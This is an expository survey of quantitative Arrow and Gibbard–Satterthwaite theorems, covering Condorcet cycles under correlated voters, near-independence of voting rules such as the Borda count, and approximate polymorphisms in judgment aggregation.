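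Above the threshold, one of the six rankings, each equally likely, dominates society, and the winner of every pair leads by a margin proportional to n. The theorem's conclusion then fails for majority voting. Majority voting returns each ranking about a sixth of the time, so it is far from fixing an alternative's place. For any fixed β, individual voters also differ from the majority often enough to keep the rule away from every dictatorship. That distance shrinks as β grows, because nearly everyone comes to have the same ranking.

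### The chance of a Condorcet winner

A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other by majority. With three alternatives and no ties, there is one exactly when the majority outcome is transitive. For β < 3/4, Koehler and Mossel show that the probability of a Condorcet winner tends to

> (3/(2π)) arccos(3/(4β − 9)).

This quantity is the probability of avoiding a paradox, although Koehler and Mossel's statement of the theorem calls it the probability of paradox. At β = 0 the formula gives (3/(2π)) arccos(−1/3), or 91.2 per cent, which is Guilbaud's number. At β = 1/2 it gives (3/(2π)) arccos(−3/7), or 96.1 per cent, so the pull towards agreement more than halves the probability of a paradox. As β approaches 3/4, the argument of the arccosine approaches −1/2 and the probability of avoiding a paradox approaches 1. Koehler and Mossel do not analyse the model at exactly 3/4.

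The formula comes from the vote margins. Let X, Y and Z be the margins for a against b, b against c, and c against a, each divided by √n. The model gives each profile a probability proportional to exp(β(X² + Y² + Z²)/2), so β = 0 gives uniform independent voters. For β < 3/4, the margins are still Gaussian in the limit, but any two have correlation −3/(9 − 4β). Sheppard's formula then gives the result.

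The pull towards agreement strengthens consistent majorities more than cyclic ones. A cycle requires all three margins to have the same sign. For uniform independent voters, the margins have variance 1/3 in the direction where all three are equal, and 4/3 in every direction where they sum to zero. The model changes these variances to 1/(3 − β) and 1/(3/4 − β), which are 0.4 and 4 at β = 1/2. As β approaches 3/4, the second grows without limit while the first hardly changes, so cycles become rare.

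### Why the theorem survives below the threshold

The proof compares the model to one with uniform, independent voters. Below the threshold, an event that is negligible in one model is also negligible in the other, a property called mutual contiguity.

The factor exp(β(X² + Y² + Z²)/2) is at least 1, so only the rescaling can make a profile less likely. At β = 1/2, the rescaling divides by about 3.3 in a large electorate. Every profile therefore keeps at least 30 per cent of its uniform probability, and P(F) is at least 30 per cent of its value for uniform independent voters.

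For the other direction, we need to know that a rare set of profiles cannot become likely in the model. The main risk is profiles with large margins, because they gain the most probability. Let m² = X² + Y² + Z². The chance of such margins among independent voters falls roughly like exp(−3m²/8), while the factor grows like exp(βm²/2). The chance falls faster than the factor grows exactly when β < 3/4.

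Now suppose that cycles are rare in the model. They are then also rare for uniform independent voters, so Mossel's theorem gives an always-transitive rule G close to F. The profiles on which F and G differ are rare for independent voters, and hence also in the model. ∎

This comparison also preserves a polynomial bound. By Hölder's inequality, an event with probability p under uniform independent voters has probability at most a constant times p^θ in the model, for any θ below 1 − 4β/3. At β = 1/2, θ can be anything below 1/3, so Keller's cubic theorem allows δ to be a constant times ε^k for any fixed k > 9.

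For k alternatives, Koehler and Mossel prove the theorem when β < 1/(k − 1) and show that mutual contiguity fails when β > 3/(k + 1). They conjecture that 3/(k + 1) is the true threshold. For four alternatives, the range from 1/3 to 3/5 remains undecided.

### Voters who influence only a partner

In a second model, Koehler and Mossel divide the voters into pairs, and each voter interacts only with their partner. Each comparison on which two partners disagree reduces the probability of their rankings by a factor of e^(2β). Different pairs are independent.

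Cycles are least likely when partners agree at an intermediate level. In a large electorate, the probability that majority voting produces a cycle falls from 8.8 per cent at β = 0 to about 7.1 per cent at β ≈ 0.503, then rises back towards 8.8 per cent. At the minimum, partners have identical rankings about 49 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for independent voters. When β is very large, partners nearly always agree, so the electorate behaves like one with half as many independent voters. Koehler and Mossel expect similar behaviour in societies made up of a few close-knit communities with little contact between them.

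A quantitative Arrow theorem for three alternatives holds in this model at every finite β. But we cannot prove it by comparison with independent voters, because counting the partners with identical rankings would almost certainly reveal which model produced a large profile. Events that are negligible in one model can therefore be nearly certain in the other.

Koehler and Mossel instead repeat Mossel's proof, treating each pair of partners as a single voter. Two partners can have any of 36 combinations of rankings, each with probability at least e^(−6β)/36, so the general reverse inequality applies when two pairs are influential. If only one pair is influential, the rule is either likely to cycle or close to a rule that depends only on those two voters. In the second case, the ordinary Arrow theorem applies to the two-voter rule.

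### Other networks

The two models are opposite extremes, since a voter interacts with everyone in one and with a single person in the other. Koehler and Mossel conjecture that a quantitative Arrow theorem holds on every network if the total influence on each voter is weak enough. Let β be the strength of each link and d the largest number of links that any voter has. They conjecture that for each k there is a positive β′ such that the theorem holds whenever βd < β′, with a δ that depends only on ε and k.

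They also ask whether, when majority voting produces cycles with probability at least γ, every independent rule far from the always-transitive class must also produce cycles with a probability bounded below in terms of k, ε and γ.

For networks in general, the answer is no. A counterexample is a committee whose members all interact with a strength just above the mean-field threshold, in an electorate whose other voters are independent. If the committee's size is small compared with the square root of the electorate's, its votes hardly affect the overall margins, and majority voting among all voters still cycles about 8.8 per cent of the time. But a rule that follows the committee's majority almost never cycles once the committee is large, and it is not close to a dictatorship or a rule that fixes an alternative's place. This does not contradict the conjecture about weak influence, because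 the committee's members influence one another too strongly.

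## Rules that are transitive but only nearly independent

The theorems so far assume exact independence and allow a few cycles. Voting methods used in practice always produce a ranking, but according to *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025), none of the ranked methods among them satisfies Arrow's independence condition.

The Borda count is a well-known example. With three alternatives, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third, and society ranks the alternatives by total points. Suppose three voters have the ranking a > b > c and two have b > c > a. Then b has 7 points and a has 6, so society ranks b above a. If the last two voters move c to the bottom, so that they have b > a > c, a rises to 8 points and overtakes b, even though no voter has changed their ranking of a and b.

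Could a transitive rule violate independence so rarely that Arrow's theorem does not constrain it in practice? A short argument reduces this question to the one that Keller's theorem settles.

### A resampling test

Suppose we draw a random profile, then a second one in which each voter keeps their order of a and b but places c again at random, with equal chances of putting it above both, between them or below both. Let η be the probability that society ranks a and b differently in the two profiles. An independent rule has η = 0 for every pair.

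If η is small, the social verdict on a and b is close to a function of the votes on that pair. For each string x of such votes, let p(x) be the share of profiles with those votes on which society ranks a above b. Two independent draws from these profiles give different verdicts with probability 2p(x)(1 − p(x)), so η is the average of this quantity over x. We round the rule by always returning the more common verdict for each x, taking n to be odd and breaking exact ties by majority. This changes the verdict on a share min(p(x), 1 − p(x)) of the profiles with votes x. Since the larger of p(x) and 1 − p(x) is at least one half, this share is at most 2p(x)(1 − p(x)). Averaging over x, rounding changes the verdict on at most a fraction η of all profiles.

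Suppose that F always returns a ranking of three alternatives, and that no pair has a resampling probability above η. Rounding all three pairs gives an independent rule G with D(F,G) ≤ 3η. G can produce a cycle only where it differs from F, so P(G) ≤ 3η. We can now apply Keller's cubic bound to G. It follows that some H in the always-transitive class satisfies

> D(F,H) ≤ 3η + (150,000 η)^(1/3), provided that 3η ≤ C,

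where C is the tiny constant in that theorem. For k alternatives, the same derivation gives a distance of order k^(8/3) × η^(1/3) when η is small enough.

The cube root is necessary, up to a logarithmic factor. This follows from modifying the two-quota rule that showed the cubic bound to be nearly optimal, so that it returns its default ranking, b > c > a, whenever it would produce a cycle. The modified rule always gives a ranking. In a large electorate where each quota is reached on 1 per cent of profiles, the original rule produced cycles with probability 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, so η for the modified rule is at most twice that for every pair. But the modified rule is almost 1 per cent away from the always-transitive class.

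Mossel and Tamuz wrote in 2009 that a transitive rule satisfying independence on most profiles must agree with a dictatorial rule on most profiles. The claim is too strong as worded, but it holds if we replace "a dictatorial rule" with "an independent rule that is always transitive".

### The Borda count and its rivals

For the Borda count, we can calculate η in a large electorate. A voter who prefers a to b gives a two more points than b if c is between them, which has probability 1/3, and one more point otherwise. The average gap is 4/3, and the average of its square is 2. When we redraw the position of c, only the part of the gap that depends on the voter's order of a and b stays the same. The total margins in the two profiles therefore have correlation

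> (4/3)²/2 = 8/9.

By Sheppard's formula, they have opposite signs with probability arccos(8/9)/π, or about 15.1 per cent. So where voters rank c affects the order of a and b quite often.

Rounding the Borda count gives majority voting, which reintroduces Condorcet cycles. The Borda count and majority voting rank a given pair differently on 10.8 per cent of profiles.

The same calculation works for other methods that award points for each place. If the top place is worth 1 point and the bottom place 0, the average gap between a and b is 2/3 whatever the middle place is worth, and the gap varies least when the middle place is worth one half. So the Borda count has the lowest η of these methods. Plurality, which counts only first choices, has a much higher η.

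A better method is to follow the majority on every pair and, if there is a cycle, overturn the verdict with the smallest margin. Reversing one comparison in a three-way cycle always leaves a ranking. In a large electorate, these rules compare as follows:

| Rule | η | Disagreement with majority on one pair |
|---|---|---|
| majority, overturning the closest verdict in a cycle | 5.3% | 2.9% |
| Borda count | 15.1% | 10.8% |
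| plurality | 26.8% | 19.6% |

In the limit, any rule that always gives a ranking and treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike has a figure of at least 2.9 per cent in both columns. Rounding such a rule gives an independent rule with the same symmetries, which by Majority Is Stablest produces cycles on at least 8.8 per cent of profiles. On each of those profiles, the original rule must disagree with the rounded rule about at least one of the three pairs. By symmetry, the two rules disagree equally often about each pair, so they disagree about each on at least 2.9 per cent of profiles. Majority voting with the closest verdict overturned is therefore as close to independence, pair by pair, as a rule with these properties can be.

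The economist Eric Maskin weakens the independence condition but still requires it to hold exactly. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, explains that Maskin's version lets the ranking of two candidates also depend on how many others each voter places between them, which is taken as a sign of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. The Borda count satisfies this condition because the number of candidates in between determines the gap in points. Gendler constructs rules for three candidates that satisfy it but are far from the Borda count, and identifies cases in which the Borda count is the only possible rule.

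### Keller's question and other measures of violation

At the end of the 2010 paper, Keller asked for a theorem that does not assume independence but relates the probability of a cycle to the rule's distance from independence. If d is the distance from F to the nearest independent rule, the argument above answers this in principle. That independent rule cycles with probability at most P(F) + d, so F is within

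> d + (50,000 (P(F) + d))^(1/3)

of the always-transitive class, provided that P(F) + d ≤ C. Because of C, however, the bound says nothing about any rule in the table. Neutral rules have a more usable bound, since rounding keeps them neutral and Kalai's theorem then gives a distance to a dictator of at most 831η, or about 16.5η when η is small.

The argument also depends on how we measure violations. Suppose we redraw the ranking of a single random voter, keeping that voter's order of a and b. Under the Borda count, this can change the verdict only if a and b are nearly tied, which has a probability of order 1/√n. The chance of a violation therefore tends to zero as the number of voters n grows, even though η stays at 15 per cent and the rule is far from a dictatorship. Adding up the chances for all n voters avoids the problem. We can turn the first profile of the resampling test into the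 second by changing one voter at a time, so η is at most this sum.

Another measure compares the result before and after a candidate withdraws. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) remove each candidate in turn and count how many pairs of the remaining candidates change order. Their independence score is 1 if no pair ever changes order and 0 if every removal reverses the whole ranking of the others. A second score measures how well the result respects majority preferences, and is 0 only if society reverses a unanimous preference. In data from 1,070 Scottish local elections, the Borda count most often had the highest scores among five methods. In one ward in 2022, its independence score was 0.93, compared with 0.80 for plurality and 0.73 for the single transferable vote, which the ward used.

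The paper's "Quantitative Arrow's Theorem" states that a rule is a dictatorship if and only if, on every profile, its independence score is 1 and its unanimity score is above 0. This restates Arrow's exact theorem in terms of the scores and has no consequence for a rule whose independence score is 0.99.

For three candidates, though, an approximation bound follows from the argument above. Once c withdraws, the result depends only on the votes between a and b, so the two-candidate results define an independent rule. If the average independence score on random profiles is 1 − α, the original rule is within 3α of that independent rule, and we can take d = 3α in the bound. For the Borda count in a large electorate, α is the 10.8 per cent in the table. With four or more candidates, the election left after removing one can still violate independence, so we would also need the scores in the smaller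 elections.

### Independence of rankings

Falik and Friedgut (2012), in *Between Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, also require a transitive outcome and relax independence, but they start from a different condition, independence of rankings. Under this condition, an alternative's place in society's ranking depends only on the place each voter gives it, so an alternative that no voter moves keeps its place.

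Neither this condition nor Arrow's implies the other. The rule that swaps the first two places in voter 1's ranking satisfies independence of rankings, because each alternative's place depends only on where voter 1 puts it. But the rule turns a > b > c into b > a > c, and a > c > b into c > a > b. Voter 1 prefers a to b in both cases, while society's order of a and b changes, so the rule violates Arrow's independence. The rule that always puts a first and ranks b and c by majority satisfies Arrow's independence. But a voter who ranks b second may have either a > b > c or c > b > a, so the places that voters give b do not determine whether society puts b second or third.

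With m ≥ 3 alternatives, a rule that always gives a ranking and satisfies independence of rankings exactly is either constant or a fixed rearrangement of one voter's ranking. Falik and Friedgut prove an approximate version. For each voter and each alternative, they redraw that voter's ranking and take the probability that the alternative keeps its place in the voter's ranking but not in society's. If these probabilities add up to at most ε over all voters and alternatives, the rule is within O(m⁸ε) of one that satisfies independence of rankings exactly.

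The bound does not depend on the number of voters, and for fixed m it is linear in ε, whereas the corresponding bound for Arrow's condition needs a cube root. Much of the difference arises because the condition used here rules out the society that makes the cube root necessary, which has one fixed pair and two contested pairs.

Falik and Friedgut's rule does not split into yes/no functions of the votes on each pair, so they cannot use the Fourier expansion that Kalai used. Instead, they represent a ranking of m alternatives by an m × m matrix with a 1 in the entry for each alternative and its place, and 0 elsewhere. Representation theory, which uses matrices to study groups such as the permutations of m objects, provides an analogue of the Fourier expansion for functions of rankings.

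The total violation is then a nonnegative quadratic expression in the rule's coefficients. It is zero exactly when society's matrix is a constant matrix plus one linear term for each voter, meaning all the weight is on levels zero and one. A rule with violation ε is within average squared distance O(m²)ε of some function of this form. The last step extends the Friedgut–Kalai–Naor theorem from sign-valued functions to ranking-valued ones. Since society's matrix must always represent a ranking, it cannot be close to a sum in which several voters each have a substantial term.

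The same proof covers rules that return less than a full ranking, such as a single winner, a committee of three, or a president and two vice-presidents. Falik and Friedgut report only "partial success" in applying the technique to Arrow's own independence condition.

### From rare manipulation to rare cycles

The best-known use of quantitative Arrow theorems concerns elections with a single winner, where strategic voting is the analogue of violating independence. A voter manipulates an election by reporting a false ranking that leads to a winner they truly prefer. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, states that if at least three alternatives can win and the rule is not a dictatorship, some voter can manipulate it on some profile. As with Arrow's theorem, this might happen on only one of the 6ⁿ profiles.

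Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, showed that manipulation cannot be so rare. Let Mᵢ be the probability that voter i gains by replacing their ranking with a random one, when all the true rankings are uniform and independent. If the rule is at distance at least ε from every dictatorship and from every rule with at most two possible winners, then

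> M₁ + … + Mₙ ≥ Cε⁶,

where C is a constant, different from Keller's. For neutral rules, the bound improves to C′ε². The proof turns a rule that voters can rarely manipulate into an independent rule that rarely cycles.

The argument begins with a version of the resampling test. Friedgut and colleagues show that if we draw two profiles with the same votes on a and b, the probability that a wins in the first and b in the second is at most 6(M₁ + … + Mₙ). To see the connection with manipulation, suppose that a voter lowers c without changing their order of a and b, and the winner changes from a to some other alternative t. If the voter originally preferred t to a, lowering c was a profitable manipulation. Otherwise the voter prefers a to t, and still does after lowering c, so a voter whose true ranking is the new one would gain by reporting the original.

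It remains to show that there are many such changes. We fix the votes between a and b, and take the set of profiles on which a wins and the set on which b wins. We then push both sets towards profiles in which c is lower, without changing their sizes. By the Fortuin–Kasteleyn–Ginibre inequality, the pushed sets overlap at least as much as independent events would. The original sets were disjoint, so pushing must have added many new profiles to them, and each of these corresponds to a change in the position of c that alters the winner.

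The next step rounds the original rule to an independent rule G. Let G rank a above b if a wins more often than b among the profiles with the same votes on that pair. If a wins the original election and is the more frequent winner in both of its comparisons, G puts a on top, so there is no cycle. G can therefore cycle only on profiles where the original winner is the less frequent winner in some comparison. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the probability of this for a given pair is at most the square root of the resampling probability.

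The earlier argument lost only a constant factor at this step because society always ranked one of a and b above the other. In a single-winner election it can lose more, because c may win most of the time. If a and b each win on a share t of the profiles with given votes, the smaller of their two shares is t, but the probability that two draws give a and then b is only t².

Finally, a quantitative Arrow theorem gives a lower bound on P(G), since G is about as far from the always-transitive class as the original rule is from dictatorships and two-winner rules. Keller's theorem gives a constant times ε³, and squaring to remove the square root turns this into a bound of order ε⁶. For neutral rules, Kalai's linear bound becomes one of order ε² in the same way.

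The constant C is as tiny as the constant it is derived from. Friedgut and colleagues therefore also use Mossel's bound with n⁻³ to get a lower bound of C″ε⁶/n⁶. They state C″ as about 10⁻⁸, but their own calculation gives about 2 × 10⁻¹³. With the sharper version of Mossel's bound derived earlier, the constant is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ for small ε.

### More than three candidates

The rounding step works for any number of alternatives, but Friedgut and colleagues could not generalize the step that goes from manipulation to resampling. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, handled neutral rules with four or more alternatives without using a quantitative Arrow theorem. They link two profiles if they differ in one voter's ranking. Many links join a profile where a wins to one where b wins, and many others join a profile where c wins to one where d wins. They construct a path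 from each link of the first kind to each link of the second. Somewhere along each path, at least three different winners must occur close together, and the exact Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then gives a manipulable profile nearby. Since no manipulable profile can account for too many paths, there must be many manipulable profiles.

Mossel and Rácz (2014), in *A Quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem Without Neutrality*, removed the remaining condition, neutrality. This condition is restrictive because it can conflict with treating all voters alike. For example, when three voters hold Condorcet's three rankings, no rule can choose a single winner without favouring either a voter or an alternative.

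The proof reuses an idea from Mossel's Arrow theorem. One voter can often switch the winner between a and b, and a different voter can often switch it between a and c. In one of the main cases, the votes on a and b nearly determine whether the first voter can do so, and the votes on a and c nearly determine whether the second can. Borell's reverse inequality then shows that both voters can do this on the same profile reasonably often. Fixing everyone else's ranking and applying the exact theorem for two voters then gives a manipulation.

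The results give these lower bounds on the probability that some voter can manipulate a random profile with k alternatives:

| Result | Rules covered | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | k = 3 | Cε⁶/n |
| Friedgut and colleagues | k = 3, neutral | C′ε²/n |
| Isaksson and colleagues | k ≥ 4, neutral | ε²/(10⁴ n³ k³⁰) |
| Mossel and Rácz | k ≥ 3 | ε¹⁵/(10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶) |

In the last row, ε is the distance to the nearest rule that nobody can ever manipulate.

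These bounds matter for Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick's 1989 proposal to choose voting rules for which finding a manipulation is computationally hard. A rule can be hard to manipulate in the worst case but easy to manipulate on most profiles. For four or more alternatives, Isaksson and colleagues show that shuffling four neighbouring alternatives in a random voter's ranking succeeds with a probability that shrinks only polynomially in n and k, so a computer can find a manipulation by repeated trials. Friedgut and colleagues caution that real votes are not uniformly distributed, and that perhaps only a small share of voters can find a manipulation efficiently.

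Some decline with n is unavoidable, because under plurality a single voter can change the winner only if the leading candidates are nearly tied, which has a probability of order 1/√n. The exponents in the last row are much larger than this requires, and Mossel and Rácz did not try to optimize them. For three alternatives and ε = 0.1, their bound exceeds the trivial one of 6⁻ⁿ only with more than about 400 voters.

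## The same question for other kinds of collective judgment

Courts and expert panels often answer several connected questions, and their majority decisions can form a combination that no member could consistently hold. In Arrow's setting with three alternatives, for example, the questions are whether a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and consistent answers cannot be all yes or all no. Researchers have since proved a quantitative theorem for every such constraint on yes/no answers, though in general the known δ is far smaller than Keller's.

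### Constraints and polymorphisms

Each of n voters answers the same m yes/no questions, and each voter's answers must form a pattern allowed by a constraint A, which is a list of patterns. Society decides each question by a function of the votes on that question alone, as Arrow's independence condition requires. The m functions are a polymorphism of A if society's answers always form an allowed pattern too. They are a δ-approximate polymorphism if this happens with probability at least 1 − δ when voters draw their allowed patterns at random.

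In Arrow's case, A contains the six sign patterns other than (+, +, +) and (−, −, −). The polymorphisms are the rules in the always-transitive class, and a δ-approximate polymorphism is an independent rule with P(F) ≤ δ.

### The sum rule

The sum rule requires the answer to the third of three questions to be yes exactly when the first two answers differ. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld studied this constraint in 1990 as a way to check whether a computer program f computes a linear function, meaning the parity of some fixed set of its input bits. Their linearity test draws two random inputs x and y and checks whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), where addition is modulo 2. A program that nearly always passes is an approximate polymorphism of the sum rule.

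A Fourier proof, which *Approximate polymorphisms of predicates* credits to Bellare and colleagues, takes only a few lines. Write no as 1 and yes as −1, so that each voter's third answer is the product of the other two, zᵢ = xᵢyᵢ. If x and y are uniform and independent, expanding all three functions gives

> E[f(x)g(y)h(z)] = Σ_S f̂(S)ĝ(S)ĥ(S).

If society obeys the sum rule with probability at least 1 − δ, the left side is at least 1 − 2δ. By Cauchy–Schwarz and Parseval's identity, the right side is at most the largest |f̂(S)|. So for some set S of voters, f agrees with the parity of S, or with its reverse, on all but a fraction δ of inputs. The same argument applies to g and h, and for small δ, S must be the same for all three. The bound is linear in δ and does not depend on the number of voters.

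### Three judges and a contract

The conjunction rule requires the third answer to be yes exactly when the first two are both yes. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) gives the standard example, in which a court must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges might vote as follows:

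| | Valid contract | Breach | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager drew attention to this problem, now known as the doctrinal paradox, in 1986. Vacca had already described a version in 1922, and Guilbaud another in 1952.

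If three judges each accept each premise with probability one half, independently of everything else, majority voting breaks the constraint on 3/32 of profiles, or 9.4 per cent. This share approaches 25 per cent as the group grows, because both premises win a quarter of the time but the conclusion almost always loses, since only about a quarter of the members accept it.

Nehama (2010), in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, used a simple observation to study rules that rarely break the constraint. A judge who rejects one premise must reject the conclusion, so changing that judge's vote on the other premise does not affect the votes on the conclusion. Let f and g decide the premises, and let h decide the conclusion. Suppose that judge i votes no on the first premise, f nevertheless returns yes, and the judge is pivotal for g. Changing the judge's vote on the second premise then changes what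 the conclusion should be, but h stays the same. One of the two profiles must therefore break the constraint. If p is the probability that society breaks it, then

> Pr[f = yes, given that judge i votes no] × Iᵢ(g) ≤ 4p.

When p = 0, this inequality implies that any judge who is pivotal for g has a veto over f, and vice versa. If neither function always returns no, a veto also makes a judge pivotal, so the same judges are pivotal for both premises. Each function then returns yes exactly when all of these judges vote yes, and h must do the same. Social choice theorists call such a rule an oligarchy. If f or g always returns no, h must too, and the function for the other premise can be anything.

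When p is positive, Nehama ignores judges whose effect is below a cutoff of order 1/n, much as Mossel did in the theorem that depends on n. He shows that the rule is within 10(n²p)^(1/5) of one that never breaks the constraint. With a hundred voters, this bound guarantees a distance below 1 per cent only if p is below 10⁻¹⁹. Nehama also allows rules that are only nearly independent, measuring the violation with the resampling test described earlier. He left open whether similar bounds hold for every constraint, or whether some constraint allows essentially new rules when society may occasionally break it.

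### Conjunctions without the number of voters

In *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (2019), Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues removed the dependence on n. They proved that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if society breaks the conjunction rule with probability at most δ, then either h and at least one of f and g are within ε of always returning no, or all three functions are within ε of the same oligarchy.

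The main difficulty appears even when one function f decides all three questions. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the votes on the conclusion are z = xy, multiplied voter by voter. If we fix x and average over y, the constraint implies that the average of f(xy) is close to λf(x), where λ is the overall average of f. But about half of the votes in x are yes, compared with only a quarter of those in xy. In a large electorate, the two sides therefore involve almost entirely different inputs, and f could follow one rule when about half the votes are yes and another when about a quarter are.

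For example, suppose f normally returns 1 if voter 1 or voter 2, or both, vote yes. When less than a third of the electorate votes yes, f instead returns 1 only if exactly one of the two does. This function nearly satisfies the averaged equation with λ = ½ but is not close to an oligarchy. It fails the original constraint only because its average is about ¾.

The theorem also settled a question in property testing. Parnas, Ron and Samorodnitsky had proposed testing whether a function is a dictator by checking that it is balanced and that f(xy) = f(x)f(y) on random inputs, but they could not prove that this test works. The theorem implies that it does, because the only balanced oligarchies are dictators.

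In their best cases, Filmus and colleagues get a δ of about exp(−C log²(1/ε)), which shrinks faster than any power of ε but much more slowly than Mossel's δ. They suggest a power of ε might be enough.

### Why each question may need its own function

*Approximate Polymorphisms* (Chase, Filmus and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to every constraint in which the last answer is a fixed function of the others, with voters who answer those other questions uniformly at random. The proof develops the idea of changing a vote that does not affect the voter's own conclusion. Unless the constraint is a sum rule or its reverse, some combination of answers to the other premises makes one premise irrelevant to the conclusion. A fixed share of voters give this combination, and Chase and colleagues redraw all of their votes on the irrelevant premise at once. Because so many votes change together, the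 argument works even when every voter has a tiny influence.

If one function decides all the questions, an approximate polymorphism need not be close to an exact one. This exception arises for the constraint NAND ("not and"), under which the last answer is no exactly when the first two are both yes. For instance, a committee might ask whether a project is safe, whether it is affordable, and whether to reject it. When the same function decides all three, the only exact polymorphisms are the rules that copy one voter.

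Now consider a function f that returns yes only if voters 1 and 2 both vote yes, except that one of them is enough when more than 60 per cent of the electorate votes yes. In a large electorate, about half of the votes on safety and on affordability are yes, compared with about three quarters of those on rejection. So f almost always needs a yes from both voters on safety and on affordability, but from only one of them on rejection. The resulting judgments are then consistent. If both voters accept both premises, society does too, and neither voter votes to reject the project. If either voter doubts a premise, that voter votes to reject the project, and society rejects both the premise and the project.

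With 1,000 voters, f breaks the constraint with probability below one in a billion, yet on uniformly random votes it differs from each dictator on at least about a quarter of inputs. If each question may have its own function, however, f is close to an exact polymorphism on the votes that each question actually receives. That polymorphism accepts each premise when both voters accept it, and accepts rejection when either voter does.

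### Every yes/no constraint

Alekseev and Filmus answered Nehama's question for all yes/no constraints in 2025. Their theorem covers every distribution with full support, meaning that it gives each allowed pattern a positive probability:

> Let A be a non-empty set of patterns of m yes/no answers, and let μ be a distribution on A with full support. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that the following holds for every number of voters n. If f₁, …, fₘ form a δ-approximate polymorphism of A when each voter independently draws a pattern from μ, then A has an exact polymorphism g₁, …, gₘ such that fⱼ and gⱼ differ with probability at most ε for every question j.

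The last probability uses the distribution of votes on question j that μ produces.

The theorem implies a quantitative Arrow theorem for three alternatives. Let A be the set of six patterns that correspond to rankings, and let μ be uniform. If P(F) ≤ δ, the theorem with ε/3 in place of ε gives three functions that form a rule G in the always-transitive class. Each differs from the corresponding pair function of F with probability at most ε/3, so D(F,G) ≤ ε. For k alternatives there are k(k − 1)/2 questions and k! allowed patterns, one for each ranking. Other choices of μ give the extension to non-uniform independent voters described earlier.

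However, the theorem does not identify the exact polymorphisms. We still need the classification based on Barberà's lemma to conclude that G is a dictatorship or fixes one alternative at the top or bottom.

### One grant and two applicants

The proof is simplest for monotone constraints, where changing a yes to a no never turns an allowed pattern into a forbidden one. Suppose a foundation has one grant and two applicants. Each voter supports one applicant or neither, and the foundation must not fund both. Let f₁ and f₂ be the voting rules for funding the first and second applicants.

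If voter 1 decides on both applicants and voters are uniform, each applicant gets the grant a third of the time, and society never funds both. If instead an applicant gets the grant when at least a third of the voters support them, then in a large electorate each applicant succeeds about half the time, but both succeed on about one profile in six. Two functions can therefore avoid conflict completely if they depend on the same influential voter, so the proof has to deal with influential voters first.

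It does so with a regularity lemma by Chris Jones. A function is regular if no voter has much influence on the low levels of its Fourier expansion. The lemma gives a committee J, of size bounded independently of n, such that for most ways the committee can vote, f₁ and f₂ become regular functions of the remaining votes. To find J, we keep adding influential voters. Fixing an influential voter's vote increases the average noise stability of the remaining function by at least a fixed amount. Noise stability cannot exceed 1, so the process must stop.

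Next, for each way that J can vote on an applicant, we replace the function that remains with the constant no if it is irregular or returns yes with probability at most ε/2. This gives functions g₁ and g₂, which differ from f₁ and f₂, respectively, with probability at most ε each.

Suppose g₁ and g₂ could still fund both applicants on some profile. With the committee's votes fixed as in that profile, the remaining functions are both regular, and each returns yes with probability more than ε/2. By a counting lemma, they both return yes with probability at least some γ that depends on ε and μ but not on n. If α is the probability of the least likely pattern, the committee votes this way with probability at least α^|J|, where |J| is the committee's size. The original rule therefore funds both applicants with probability at least α^|J| × γ. If δ is smaller than this, we have a contradiction,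 so g₁ and g₂ are an exact polymorphism.

Borell's inequality cannot prove the counting lemma, because no voter ever supports both applicants. Alekseev and Filmus draw the votes in two stages. The first stage settles both answers for most voters. For a small random share of voters, it fixes one answer at no and leaves the other open until the second stage. By the "It Ain't Over Till It's Over" theorem of Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz, if a regular function returns yes with probability at least ε, it usually still has a noticeable probability of returning yes after most of the votes are known. No voter has both answers open, so the second stage decides the two applicants independently. Society therefore funds both with a probability bounded away from zero.

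For general constraints, neither yes nor no is always a safe answer, so replacing irregular functions with the constant "no" could cause new violations. Alekseev and Filmus instead reveal most of the votes outside the committee at random, and round each function to yes or no if the revealed votes nearly settle its result. Constraints that contain a sum rule need another step, because a parity can depend on every voter, and then no small committee can approximate it. For these constraints, they first extend linearity testing to all distributions with full support, with δ proportional to ε, and replace the functions involved with exact parities.

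### Removing triangles from a graph

Alekseev and Filmus modelled the monotone proof on the triangle removal lemma of graph theory. According to the lemma, if a large graph contains only a tiny share of all possible triangles, we can destroy every triangle by removing a small share of the possible edges. A quantitative Arrow theorem has the same form, with cycles in place of triangles and changes to the rule in place of removed edges.

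The proof for graphs uses Szemerédi's regularity lemma to divide the vertices into a bounded number of parts, so that the edges between most pairs of parts look random. It then removes all edges inside each part, and all edges between two parts if those edges are few or do not look random. Any remaining triangle would have its vertices in three parts with many random-looking edges between each pair, and these parts would contain far more triangles than the graph has. The committee's possible votes correspond to the parts, and rounding a function to "no" corresponds to removing edges.

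### The price of generality

For general constraints, the proof gives a δ of tower type, so 1/δ can be as large as a tower of powers (2 to the 2 to the 2, and so on) whose height grows as ε shrinks.

The tower comes from how the committee grows. When some of the remaining functions are irregular, the proof may have to add a different voter for each way the current members can vote, so a committee of s members can grow to s + 2ˢ. Starting from zero, the size can go to 1, 3, 11, 2,059 and then a number with 620 digits. Since δ is exponentially small in the committee's size, it becomes extremely small after a few steps.

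In the monotone case, Alekseev and Filmus avoid this by consulting voters one at a time and choosing each new voter based on the votes so far. Each round then adds only one voter to any sequence of votes, and δ is exponentially small in a power of 1/ε. They have not managed to use this method for general constraints.

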